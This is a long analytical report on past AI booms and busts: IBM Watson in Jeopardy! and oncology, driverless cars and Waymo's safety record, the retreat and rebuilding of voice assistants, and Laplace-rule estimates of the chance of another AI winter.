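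The result was Watson. It handled a clue such as "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", where the answer is Richard Nixon, in five steps:

1. **Analyse the clue.** Watson works out what kind of answer the clue requires. Here "he" points to a man.
2. **Generate candidates.** It searches a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news reports and literature, and extracts several hundred possible answers. For about 85% of clues, the right answer was among the top 250. If it was missing at this stage, Watson could not get the clue right.
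3. **Filter.** Quick tests reduce the list to about 100.
4. **Score the evidence.** Watson searches again for each remaining candidate, and more than 50 scoring programs rate what it finds. One passage reads "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A scorer that counts shared words rates Ford and Nixon almost equally. Another compares the grammar of the clue and the passage, finds that Nixon received the pardon, and rates him higher.
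5. **Rank.** A formula adds up the scores, giving each scorer a weight that the researchers had set by training on 25,000 old clues with known answers. It then turns the total into a probability, and Watson buzzes only if the probability is high enough.

A mediocre program can look strong if it accurately estimates how likely each of its answers is to be right, because it can skip the clues it would get wrong. Ferrucci and colleagues compare two imaginary programs that would each get 40% of all clues right. The first has useless estimates, so it gets 40% right however many clues it attempts. The second has perfect estimates, so it gets 80% right if it answers only the half of the clues it is most confident about.

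Watson defeated two human champions at IBM's laboratory in January 2011, and the match aired on television a month later. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recalls headlines around the world. His team had warned in 2010 that a few games were too small a sample to measure how well a program answers questions. The team had also begun to adapt the system to medicine.

### Why cancer was harder

IBM sold its medical products under the name Watson Health. The best known, Watson for Oncology, took a cancer patient's details and sorted the possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended".

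A Jeopardy! contestant gets only a sentence or two per clue, while a patient's record may run to hundreds of pages by many people. One note might give a tumour's size as two centimetres and a later scan three, while another hospital still has the laboratory results. Somebody has to collect and reconcile this information before any program can search for treatments. IBM and the producers of Jeopardy! had also agreed to leave out clues with pictures or sound, but cancer doctors need scans.

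The lack of known right answers was an even bigger problem. Each of the 25,000 old Jeopardy! clues had an accepted answer, so IBM could use them to work out which of Watson's scoring algorithms were reliable. A medical record shows which treatment a patient received and what happened next, but nobody knows what would have happened with a different one. Similar cases are also scarce. If a hospital sorts 250 bowel cancer patients by two sites (colon and rectum), three stages of disease and five kinds of treatment, it gets 30 groups with an average of about eight patients each.

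On the quiz show Jeopardy!, Watson could skip hard clues and still win by answering the others. Doctors most need advice about hard cases, so a program that gives good advice only on routine ones helps them little.

IBM dealt with the lack of answers by having specialists at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, teach the system which treatments they preferred. This resembled the 1980s method, in which engineers interviewed specialists and wrote down their rules, and it had a similar drawback, because somebody had to update the system's advice as treatments changed.

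It also gave Watson for Oncology the treatment preferences of a well-funded American hospital. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, a paper on how such systems affect experienced and inexperienced cancer doctors, summarises studies from Asia. In a Thai review, disagreements between doctors and Watson often came from regional guidelines, while in a Chinese review the main reason was cost. The New York specialists might have agreed with the Chinese doctors if their own patients had faced the same bills.

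### What the hospital studies measured

Researchers usually tested Watson for Oncology by measuring its concordance, the share of patients for whom its advice matched the decision of the hospital's own specialist team.

| Study | Concordance |
|---|---|
| India | Lung 96%, breast 93%, rectal 93%, colon 81% |
| Thailand, first review | Lung 91%, colorectal 89%, stomach 78%, breast 76% |
| Thailand, extended to 590 cases | 81% for past cases, 80% for new ones |
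| China | Lung 97%, breast 79% |
| Shanghai, 250 patients with colorectal cancer | 91% |

The last figure comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, which also found that agreement dropped to 72% for stage II rectal cancer.

These rates look high partly because of how the studies defined agreement. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies with 2,463 patients and counted a match whenever the team's choice was in either of Watson's top two groups. If Watson puts four of six possible treatments in those groups, a doctor who picks one of the six at random will match it 67% of the time. In that case, a rate of 80% would be only 13 percentage points better than chance.

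Most of the studies were also small or looked back at old records. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the charts of patients whom one hospital's team had seen over six months. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) covered 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer. In the larger Thai study, agreement on rectal cancer was 94% for past cases and 76% for new ones, while agreement on cervical cancer went from 56% to 78%. Swings that large suggest there were few patients with each cancer. Some studies were not independent either. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system’s recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021), from a Bangkok hospital, had IBM Watson Health employees among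 its co-authors.

But the main weakness of concordance is that it can't show whether patients benefited. Suppose Watson agrees with the team about nine patients in ten. The team learns nothing new about those nine, and the study doesn't show who was right about the tenth. A hospital would need to know whether patients lived longer or doctors saved time, and concordance doesn't measure either.

### The money IBM and its customers spent

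MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston abandoned its own cancer adviser, which it was building with Watson. According to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017), an audit found that the hospital had spent $62.1 million and skirted the University of Texas System's purchasing rules. The audit is good evidence of the cost but weaker evidence about the technology, since a badly managed purchase can fail even when the product is sound.

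IBM spent far more than its customers did. It bought companies that held medical data or made medical software, including Merge Healthcare for $1 billion in 2015 and Truven Health Analytics for $2.6 billion in 2016. The purchases gave IBM more records of what doctors had done, but these could not supply the missing answers about which decisions would have been right. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and software to Francisco Partners, an investment firm, for an undisclosed price.

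### Ford, General Motors and their dates

The carmakers' promises were easier to check than IBM's. In 2016 Ford promised a driverless car with no steering wheel or pedals for 2021. In 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the company they were paying to develop the technology. General Motors said in 2017 that it would run driverless taxis in several cities in 2019. Its subsidiary, Cruise, began charging passengers for driverless rides in June 2022, and only in San Francisco.

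In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi, which hit and dragged her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. Huxiu puts Cruise's total losses at more than $10 billion.

Other companies have since done much of what Ford and General Motors promised. Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, was carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas in late 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*. That was five years after the date Ford had promised.

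### Why the last errors are the hardest to remove

A car that follows lanes and stops at red lights can handle nearly every mile. Most of the remaining errors come from unusual situations, which are each rare but come in very many kinds. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles. It then meets one of them about every 1,000 miles.

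Teaching the car to handle 1,000 of these kinds of odd event takes an enormous amount of work, yet it raises the average distance between events the car can't handle only from 1,000 miles to about 1,100. Engineers also have to find the events first, and a company that has driven a million test miles will have met fewer than one kind in ten. An impressive demonstration is therefore poor evidence that a car is nearly ready, and a company that extrapolates from its early progress will promise a date that is too early.

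IBM's researchers had found the same pattern in Jeopardy! clues. In a sample of 20,000, they found 2,500 different words for the kind of answer wanted, such as "country" or "maneuver", and the 200 most common covered less than half the clues. So they built general methods instead of preparing for each kind of answer separately. But a wrong answer in a quiz costs a little money, and Watson could decline to buzz. A car in traffic can't skip the hard parts of a street, and if it stops, it may block the road.

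Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has had a variety of problems. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes Waymo cars entering flooded streets in Texas and Georgia, passing school buses with flashing red lights, and shutting down during a power cut in San Francisco. Construction zones were the most persistent problem. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 to improve how they handled closures, and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. It returned its cars to freeways at the end of July, but in November three of them drove into a closed construction area near Burlingame, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways.

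Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere in the US. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* also reports that CNN had found hundreds of incidents in which driverless taxis struggled with obstacles that people handle by instinct. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated.

Remote staff help with some of these situations. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California between July and September 2026, about one every 200 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. Not every stop is an error, and requesting help is better than guessing, but the cars still meet many situations they can't resolve alone.

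### Waymo's rides and crashes

Despite these failures, Waymo's service has grown about tenfold in two and a half years. Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) gives about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026, across 15 markets. Hubbard's figures for September 2026 show about 357,000 weekly rides in California, so up to 70% of rides are in one state. California rides that month were 50% higher than a year earlier, but the July-to-September total was 3% lower than in the previous quarter, probably because of the freeway pause. Cars in California also drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger, up from 41.1%, which makes each ride more expensive to provide.

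Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from its percentages:

| Crashes involving | Human drivers, expected | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 |
| An airbag going off | About 437 | About 80 |
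| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 183 |

Waymo calculated these figures itself, but from crash reports that the federal government requires and publishes, so outsiders can check them. It also adjusted the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Three serious crashes are too few for a precise rate, but even if the true number were ten, the reduction would be more than 80%. An earlier Waymo study, covering 56.7 million miles, found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, close to the latest figure of 93%.

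The figures for human drivers exclude freeways, so they can't show whether California was right to call Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" there. There is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on city streets. This is compatible with CNN's findings, because the cars avoid many ordinary human mistakes but make other, strange ones.

### Funding that left and came back

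Investors had given up on much of the industry before this recovery. Huxiu's compilers added up the investment in driverless-car companies, in 2025 dollars:

| Period | Funding |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $11.1 billion |
| 2023 | $1.7 billion |
| January to November 2026 | $18.7 billion |

Funding for driverless-car companies fell 85% in two years, then grew elevenfold in the next three, but most of the new money went to Waymo. From 2016 to 2021, 35 companies raised money, and Cruise received the most, with 23% of the total. From 2024 to 2026, 30 companies raised money, and Waymo received 68%. If Waymo's share in 2026 was similar, all the others together raised about $6 billion that year, roughly half of what the industry raised in 2021. The recovery has therefore been much weaker for a typical driverless-car company than for the technology or for Waymo.

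Waymo had some advantages over Watson Health that had little to do with money. Its engineers can count crashes and remote stops, change the software, and see whether the count falls over the next few million miles. Agreement with doctors gave IBM's engineers no comparable way to tell whether a change had helped. Waymo could also limit its service to streets its cars handled well, and when freeways went badly, it kept its other routes open. Its passengers only have to order a ride, while hospitals had to feed patients' records into Watson, much as buyers of expert-system shells had to supply the rules.

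Waymo also had a patient owner in Alphabet, which makes it harder to say how much of its survival was due to its technology. Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo AI after missing their target date, and General Motors gave up on Cruise after the accident in San Francisco. Argo or Cruise might have survived with an owner as rich as Alphabet, though Cruise had already lost more than $10 billion.

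### Does a failed product line count as a bust?

Driverless cars had a bust by the definition used here, since spending on the technology fell steeply after a boom. IBM's sale of Watson Health doesn't count as one, because one company selling one business doesn't show that spending on a technology has collapsed. Investment in medical AI did fall by 75% in the two years after 2021, according to Huxiu, but rising interest rates and falling technology shares explain the timing better than Watson does. MD Anderson had abandoned its Watson project by early 2017, years before the fall, and investment in driverless cars fell in the same two years.

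Neither case was an AI winter. Stanford's AI Index, as cited by Huxiu, puts worldwide private investment in AI at $145.4 billion in 2021, $104.3 billion in 2023 and $344.7 billion in 2025. Driverless cars account for less than a quarter of the 28% fall between 2021 and 2023, though this comparison is rough because the figures for driverless cars and for AI as a whole count investments differently. Investors had moved their money to other kinds of AI by the time Waymo's service took off.

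Counting every failed line of AI as a bust, along with the AI winter of the late 1980s, would greatly exaggerate how often AI as a whole loses its funding. Huxiu could compare a line's funding with the year before in 84 cases, and in 14 of them, or one in six, funding had fallen by more than half. But total private investment in AI never fell by more than 22% in a single year after 2013.

Leaving them out would also distort the estimate, because working out how often a disappointment in AI spreads to the whole field requires counting the disappointments that didn't spread. Driverless cars are the clearest example. Someone deciding whether to buy a particular product or invest in a particular company should count both cases as failures, because Waymo's success did not recover the money MD Anderson spent or the money spent on Argo AI and Cruise.

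Driverless cars attracted less than a tenth of private AI investment in 2021, so the rest of the field could easily absorb their collapse. In the 1980s, expert systems made up most of what companies bought as AI, and little else could take their place when they failed. Language models are closer to expert systems in their share of the field, so the mild effect of the driverless-car bust is weak evidence about what would happen if language models disappointed investors.

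## Why did the chatbots and voice assistants of the mid-2010s retreat?

The chatbots and voice assistants of the 2010s are a closer comparison with today's boom than driverless cars are, because their makers, like today's, promised that people would soon use computers by talking to them. Apple put its assistant Siri on the iPhone in 2011. Amazon launched Alexa on the Echo home speaker in 2014, and Google Assistant followed in 2016.

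Microsoft, whose assistant was called Cortana, made the largest claims. In March 2016 its head, Satya Nadella, presented a plan named "Conversations as a Platform" at Build, its conference for software developers. He said that computers with intelligence about their users could have as profound an impact as the graphical interface, the web and touch screens (official transcript, Microsoft, *Satya Nadella and Terry Myerson*, 2016). Four months later, Microsoft's *Progress in the shift to conversational computing* (2016) described a world in which "bots are the new apps". A bot, or chatbot, is a program that people use by exchanging messages.

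Facebook opened Messenger to other companies' bots in April 2016. Harvard's *Facebook Bets Big on Bots with Messenger Platform* notes that Messenger had 900 million monthly users, and that Mark Zuckerberg promised they would never have to call the florist 1-800-FLOWERS again. Neither he nor Nadella named a year, so a count of dated promises like Huxiu's would leave out both forecasts.

| Product | Launch | What happened next |
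|---|---|---|
| Siri (Apple) | 2011 | Apple promised a rebuilt version in 2024 and previewed it in 2026 |
| Cortana (Microsoft) | 2014 | Microsoft dropped it from phones in 2021 and from Windows in 2023 |
| Alexa (Amazon) | 2014 | Amazon cut staff in 2022 and launched a rebuilt version, Alexa+, in 2025 |
| M (Facebook) | 2015 | Facebook closed it in January 2018 |
| Tay (Microsoft) | March 2016 | Microsoft withdrew it within a day |
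| Messenger bots (Facebook) | April 2016 | Facebook scaled back its use of AI in them in 2017 |
| Google Assistant | 2016 | Google began replacing it with Gemini, its language model, in 2025 |

### How Alexa handled a request

*Just ASK*, by Kumar, Tucker and colleagues at Amazon (2017), describes how developers could add abilities, which Amazon called skills, to Alexa. For each skill, the developer supplied a list of intents (the actions a user might want), sample sentences for each intent, and a program that carried out the action. Each intent could have slots, which are blanks that the user's request fills in.

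One of Amazon's examples is a skill for horoscopes. It has a single intent, GetHoroscope, with one slot for the star sign and another for the date. Suppose a user opens the skill and asks what the horoscope for Leo will be on Friday:

1. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text. It favours words that the developer's samples contain, so it is more likely to hear "Leo" than "Rio".
2. A classifier compares the text with the sample sentences and chooses the intent GetHoroscope.
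3. Another program fills the slots with "Leo" and Friday's date.
4. Alexa sends the intent and the slots to the developer's program, which looks up the horoscope and sends back a text.
5. Alexa reads the text aloud.

If the user asks whether a Leo and a Scorpio would make a good couple, the skill has no intent that covers the question. The classifier may pick GetHoroscope because the sentence contains a star sign, and Alexa then reads out Leo's horoscope. Or it may find no match, and Alexa apologises.

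To fix this, the developer has to add a second intent with two slots for star signs. People might ask whether the two signs get along, suit each other or ought to marry, so the new intent needs sample sentences for each question. Somebody has to write an answer for every pair of signs, which makes 78 answers if two people can share a sign. The developer then has to check that requests meant for GetHoroscope don't go to the new intent. The skill can now do two things, but it needs a third intent to answer a user who asks which sign will have the best week.

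Errors also add up. To handle the horoscope request, the system must get four things right: the words, the intent and the two slots. If each is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right about 92% of the time.

### Thousands of skills that few people could find

Kumar and colleagues recall that Amazon's own software teams wanted voice features much faster than the company's language experts could build them. Amazon made a toolkit so that other engineers could build them, first inside the company and then outside it. Developers had built more than 25,000 Alexa skills by November 2017 and were adding hundreds a week. *4 Reasons Why People Ditch Their Alexa Devices* (Schmid, 2026) gives a total of over 100,000.

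The extra skills did not make Alexa much better at understanding an ordinary request. Amazon isolated each skill so that a bad one could not disrupt the basic functions, and customers had to enable a skill before they could use it. While a skill was running, they could not use Alexa's own abilities. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions made skills harder to reach and conversation less natural.

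They also admit that a model trained on the few sentences a developer could supply was unlikely to be very good. Amazon compensated by sharing data between skills and by guaranteeing that Alexa would recognise any sentence that exactly matched one the developer had listed, though other wordings still depended on a statistical guess.

Users adapted to voice assistants. In *Amazon’s Panos Panay on ‘unlearning’ Alexa speak*, Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business, said the company had spent ten years teaching people a language of short, direct commands.

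### Bots that needed a person

The Messenger bots disappointed within a year. In early 2017 the technology news site The Information reported that they could complete only 30% of requests without a human stepping in, a result MediaPost covered in *Facebook Chatbots Hit 70% Failure Rate*. The Register's *Confirmed* (2017) verified that Facebook had scaled back its use of AI in the bots. Companies were leaving too. The clothing retailer Everlane, one of Facebook's first partners, went back to email, according to Digiday's *Drop it like it's bot*.

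The 70% figure is second-hand and combines good and bad bots. A bot that answers three customers in ten and passes the others to a person could still save a shop some money, but it could not fulfil Zuckerberg's promise to replace the telephone. Glaser (2017), in *Less chat, more info*, mentions two causes besides weak AI: people expected the wrong things of the bots, and many had never heard of them.

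Facebook's assistant, M, was not limited to a fixed list of intents, because employees completed the requests that the software could not handle. M could therefore do far more than Alexa, but each extra user meant more work for the staff. Facebook never offered this version beyond a small group in California.

A week before Nadella's speech, Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot that had no fixed script and learned from the messages it received. Users sent it abuse, it began to post offensive tweets, and Microsoft had to apologise. Scientific American's *Facebook Messenger Looks to Shed Bot Baggage* blames the company for letting the bot accept whatever came in. The horoscope skill could not have failed this way, because every reply came from a program its developer had written. In 2016, then, a company could keep control of a bot only by keeping it narrow.

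### What Amazon lost on cheap speakers

Amazon has sold more than 600 million Alexa devices, according to Schmid. It priced the Echo at cost because it expected owners to shop by voice. McGraw Hill's *Amazon's Echo Fails to Live up to Expectations* (2022) quotes an internal document saying the company wanted to make money when people used its devices, not when they bought them. Mobile World Live compares the plan to selling razor handles cheaply to profit from the blades.

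Owners of Amazon's Alexa devices didn't make the purchases that were meant to earn the company money. They asked for the weather, played music and set alarms, all of which was free. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Thurrott's *Amazon Reportedly Lost Over $25 Billion on its Devices Business* repeats a former senior employee's worry that Amazon had hired 10,000 people to build "a smart timer". The $25 billion also includes losses on Kindles, Fire TV sticks and video doorbells, so Alexa's share is unknown.

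Amazon effectively stopped hiring for the Echo in 2019, and in late 2022 it concentrated a round of layoffs in the division responsible for Alexa. A spokesman said at the time the company was as optimistic about Alexa as ever, according to Fortune (2022).

Amazon may have taken so long to cut back because it relied on misleading figures of its own. According to GeekWire's summary of the Journal's report, internal measures gave a rosy view of how much Alexa added to sales elsewhere in the company. Such a measure overstates a product's value if it includes purchases that customers would have made anyway. For example, someone who orders dog food every month after buying an Echo may already have been ordering it monthly.

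The best recent figures on use come from Amazon itself, at the launch of Alexa+ in Japan in October 2026. *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), a Japanese report of the event, gives three:

- Customers in Japan had interacted with Alexa nearly 30 billion times in three years.
- In the past year Alexa had carried out more than 2.6 billion actions on lights, air conditioners and other household devices.
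- People had played more than 520 million hours of music on Echo devices in the same year.

That makes roughly 10 billion interactions a year. Household commands could account for about a quarter of them, though this share is uncertain because one request to turn off all the lights may count as several actions. The figures Amazon chose were about light switches and music, even though it had no reason to make Alexa look trivial.

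### Rebuilding the assistants on language models

ChatGPT's release made the old design look outdated, and Amazon, Google and Apple all began replacing it. In the new assistants, a language model receives the request and a description of each function it can use, such as playing music on a chosen speaker. It then chooses which functions to call and fills in the slots, so developers don't have to list the intents or write sample sentences for them.

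At the launch of Alexa+, Panay said it would understand a request to play music everywhere without waking the baby (Engadget, *Alexa+ is a smarter, more conversational AI version of Amazon's digital assistant*, 2025). The model can use the speakers' names and the common knowledge that babies sleep in nurseries to leave out the nursery speaker. With the old Alexa, a developer would have had to anticipate a request for music in every room except one with a sleeping child.

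Language models removed only part of the engineering work. Amazon still has to connect Alexa+ to Uber and OpenTable before it can order a taxi or book a table, and according to MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27*, Siri can act only in apps whose developers have added support for it. But developers now need to build each function only once, and the model can combine functions that nobody planned to use together. One of MacRumors' sample requests is for directions to the post office with a stop at a coffee shop on the way.

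These replacements also ran late. Amazon announced a more conversational Alexa in 2023, but didn't open Alexa+ to early users until 2025 or to everyone in the US until February 2026. Apple showed its new Siri in 2024 and planned to release it with iOS 18 that year, then moved it to iOS 27, two years later. *Siri in iOS 27* (MacRumors, 2026) attributes the delay to an underlying design that wasn't good enough. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would partly power the new Siri, according to *Amazon's big plan to beat ChatGPT* (Eadicicco, 2026).

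### How well they worked in 2026

In March 2026 an Amazon director told Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* that tens of millions of Prime members were using Alexa+. The director said they talked to it twice as much as to the old Alexa and completed three times as many purchases.

These multiples are hard to interpret without the numbers they started from. If one user in a hundred used to buy something by voice each month, three in a hundred do now. People also talk more to an assistant that asks them questions. Google, for instance, recently began requiring users who want to announce a message around the house to ask to broadcast, wait for a reply, and then give the message. ChannelNews' *Google’s Latest Gemini for Home Update Is Frustrating Users* (2026) reports that Google did this to reduce misunderstandings, but it also doubles the exchanges needed.

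Reviewers found that the new assistants could do more but were less dependable at simple jobs. In Android Authority's *I upgraded to Gemini for Google Home, but I almost regret it* (2026), the reviewer asked how long to blanch broccoli before putting it in the air fryer. The old speaker misheard "air fryer" as "Air France", but Gemini still gave useful advice because the rest of the sentence made the meaning clear. Google Assistant would probably have apologised. A few days later, the reviewer repeated the question, and Gemini gave a completely different answer, although it got every word right this time.

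This inconsistency matters much more for an alarm than for a conversation. ChannelNews reports complaints that alarms and automations that had worked under Google Assistant became erratic under Gemini. *4 Of The Weirdest Alexa Habits Users Have Encountered* (Trock, 2026) reports that Alexa+ users complained about lights, schedules and wrong addresses, and that some switched back. The reviewer in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026) ("I tested Alexa+ and switched it off in annoyance after a week") also switched back. He had wanted a remote control for his home and thought Amazon had spoiled the part that worked.

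A small loss of reliability is enough to cause such annoyance. Suppose a household gives 20 simple commands a day. If the old assistant got 99% of them right, it failed once every five days. If the new one gets 97% right, it fails three times in five days, and the family notices, even if it can also plan a holiday.

Some of this is improving. Google finished speeding up common household commands in November (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats*). *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users* (Steele, 2026) found that Reddit users, who had mostly complained for a year, were beginning to praise it. Owners of Google's speakers will have little choice but to switch to Gemini, since the old assistant stops working on them in August 2027 (Grush, 2026, *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home*).

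Early reviews of the new Siri in iOS 27 were mixed too. Christoffel (2026) was delighted after a month with the test version (*iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*), while Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* called it "practical but plain".

All of this evidence comes from individual reviewers and from people annoyed enough to post online, so it shows what kinds of error occur but not how often. Outsiders can judge driverless cars fairly well from Waymo's crash record, but no comparable record exists for voice assistants.

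### A failed idea or an early one

There is only weak evidence that chatbots and voice assistants retreated because people never wanted to talk to computers. People bought hundreds of millions of speakers and used them mainly as radios, clocks and light switches. But the assistants understood only short commands and failed at most other requests, so owners soon learned to stop making them. We can't infer from this what people would ask of a machine that understood whole sentences.

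ChatGPT, which reached a mass audience six years after Nadella's speech, is the best evidence for the other reading, that the idea came too early. The bots of 2016 failed largely because their developers had to foresee every request, and language models have mostly removed that need. Nadella was right that people would come to use computers through ordinary conversation, although OpenAI made this popular, not Microsoft's own bots. It is still unclear whether conversation will change computing as much as the web did.

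Amazon's plan to earn money from cheap speakers looks more like a failed idea. It depended on people wanting to shop by voice, and an assistant that understands them better may not help much, since shoppers usually want to see products and compare prices. Amazon has had more success with a chatbot in its shopping app and on its website. The chatbot, renamed Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, is separate from the voice assistant. Amazon says more than 400 million customers have used it in the past twelve months (Modern Retail, *Amazon says more than 400M customers have used Alexa for Shopping*, 2026). Its users spend 50% more than other customers, but people about to buy something are also the most likely to consult a shopping chatbot.

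Amazon now sells the Alexa+ assistant itself for $20 a month in the US, but includes it in Prime, which costs less. Hardly anyone has a reason to buy it separately, so it will be difficult to tell from subscriptions how much people value it.

The retreat did not spread to the rest of AI. Facebook scaled back its bots in 2017 and Amazon stopped hiring for the Echo in 2019, but private investment in AI as a whole did not collapse after either cutback. Like driverless cars, the assistants disappointed without causing an AI winter. They were only one of many uses of deep learning, and the companies that made them could cover the losses with income from their other businesses.

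## What chance of another winter do so few cycles imply?

AI has had very few winters from which to estimate the chance of another. A forecaster can use either the share of booms that ended in a winter or the share of years in which a winter began.

### Counting booms

On the usual account, AI had two booms before the 2010s, and a winter followed both. Dividing two by two gives a 100% chance that the next boom will end the same way, but nobody should be that sure after two cases. The rule of succession, a formula by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is more cautious:

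chance of a winter = (b + 1) / (n + 2)

Here *n* is the number of past booms and *b* is the number that ended in a winter. The rule in effect adds two imaginary booms to the record, one that ended in a winter and one that didn't. Two winters in two booms therefore become three in four, or 75%.

Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains the formula with billiard balls. A ball rolls onto a table and stops at a random point. Its distance from the left edge, as a share of the table's length, represents the unknown chance that a boom ends in a winter. Each boom is another ball, which counts as ending in a winter if it stops to the left of the first.

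After two booms and two winters there are three balls on the table, and the first is furthest to the right. A fourth ball can stop to the left of all three, in either of the two gaps between them, or to the right of all three. Every order of the balls is equally likely, so each of these four places has a chance of one in four. Three of them are to the left of the first ball, so the chance of another winter is 75%.

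If Haigh is right that the 1970s had no winter, only one of the two booms ended in a winter, and the rule gives 2/4, or 50%. Counting the 2010s as a third boom, which had no winter after it, lowers this to 2/5, or 40%.

The random position of the first ball means that, before looking at any booms, the forecaster considers every chance from 0% to 100% equally plausible. Statisticians call such a starting assumption a prior. A LessWrong post, *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession*, objects to this one because many processes rarely succeed, so chances close to zero deserve more weight. The Jeffreys prior gives extra weight to chances near both 0% and 100%, which changes the formula to (b + ½) / (n + 1).

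| What one counts | Winters and booms | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior | 90% range, Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winters in the 1970s and 1980s | 2 in 2 | 75% | 83% | 37% to 98% |
| The same, with the 2010s as a boom without a winter | 2 in 3 | 60% | 63% | 25% to 90% |
| A winter only after the 1980s boom | 1 in 2 | 50% | 50% | 14% to 86% |
| The same, with the 2010s as a boom without a winter | 1 in 3 | 40% | 38% | 10% to 75% |

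The last column gives the range that contains the true chance with 90% probability, assuming Laplace's prior. Changing the count shifts the estimate by up to 35 percentage points under Laplace's rule, while changing the prior shifts it by at most 8.

### Why the ranges are so wide

If the true chance that a boom ends in a winter is 40%, two booms in a row would both end in winters 16% of the time. If the true chance is 90%, this would happen 81% of the time. Two winters in two booms therefore favour the higher figure by only about five to one, whereas ten in ten would favour it by more than three thousand to one.

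The rule also assumes that booms are independent of each other, but AI's first two were not. ARPA paid for much of the research in both, many of the same people led the field, and both relied on hand-written rules. If one weakness ended both booms, the two winters are closer to one piece of evidence than to two. Treating them as a single boom with a single winter gives a 67% chance of another winter, with a range from 22% to 97%.

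The present boom uses a different technique and has different funders, so it resembles the early booms less than they resembled each other. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* similarly objects to using the rule for AI progress because the technology improves over time, which makes later trials unlike earlier ones.

Hindsight may also inflate the share of booms that ended badly. People remember a boom partly because of its crash, and a rise in spending that levels off gently may never be called a boom. The 2010s are a doubtful case, because if Kahn is right that the boom never stopped, the third boom hasn't ended and the count goes back to one winter in two.

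A bigger reference class would narrow the ranges. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports that three in four of some 200 technology booms that needed a physical buildout ended in a bust, but these include British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s.

### Counting years

An estimate of the chance that a boom ends in a winter does not include when the winter would start. If the present boom has a 50% chance of ending in a winter, that winter could start in 2028 or in 2050. A company about to sign a ten-year lease, as Symbolics did just before its market collapsed, needs to know the chance of a winter within those ten years.

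Laplace's rule gives different answers depending on how a period of time is divided into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) illustrate this in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* with a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. One seismologist treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3, or 67%. Her assistant treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. The answers differ because a uniform prior on the chance of a quiet decade is a different assumption from a uniform prior on the chance of a quiet year.

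The way around this is to estimate a rate instead of counting trials:

1. Assume that winters begin at random, at a constant average rate of λ (the Greek letter lambda) per year. The chance that none begins in the next *t* years is then e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. If a winter begins once every fifty years on average, λ is 0.02, and the chance of none in ten years is about 82%.
2. Nobody knows λ, so give every possible rate a weight. The Jeffreys prior for a rate gives each one a weight of 1/√λ, which favours low rates.
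3. Multiply each weight by how well that rate predicts the record of *k* winters in *T* years. This factor is λ^k × e^(−λT), so it favours rates close to *k* winters in *T* years.
4. Average the chance from step 1 over all the rates, using the weights from step 3.

The average works out at (T / (T + t))^(k + ½). This is the chance of no winter, so the chance of at least one is:

chance of a winter within t years = 1 − (T / (T + t))^(k + ½)

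*T* is the 70 years from the Dartmouth meeting in 1956 to 2026. For the next ten years, the fraction is 70/80, or 0.875. With one past winter, the chance of another in that time is 1 − 0.875^1.5, or 18%. With two, it is 1 − 0.875^2.5, or 28%.

Sevilla and Erdil use a different prior, 1/λ, because it gives the same answer whether one measures time in days or years. This prior changes the exponent from *k* + ½ to *k*. They recommend *k* when the record starts at the first event, since such a record was bound to contain that event. When the record starts at a date chosen for some other reason, as 1956 was here, they recommend *k* + 1.

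| Assumptions | One past winter | Two past winters |
|---|---|---|
| Next 4 years, Jeffreys prior | 8% | 13% |
| Next 10 years, Jeffreys prior | 18% | 28% |
| Next 20 years, Jeffreys prior | 31% | 47% |
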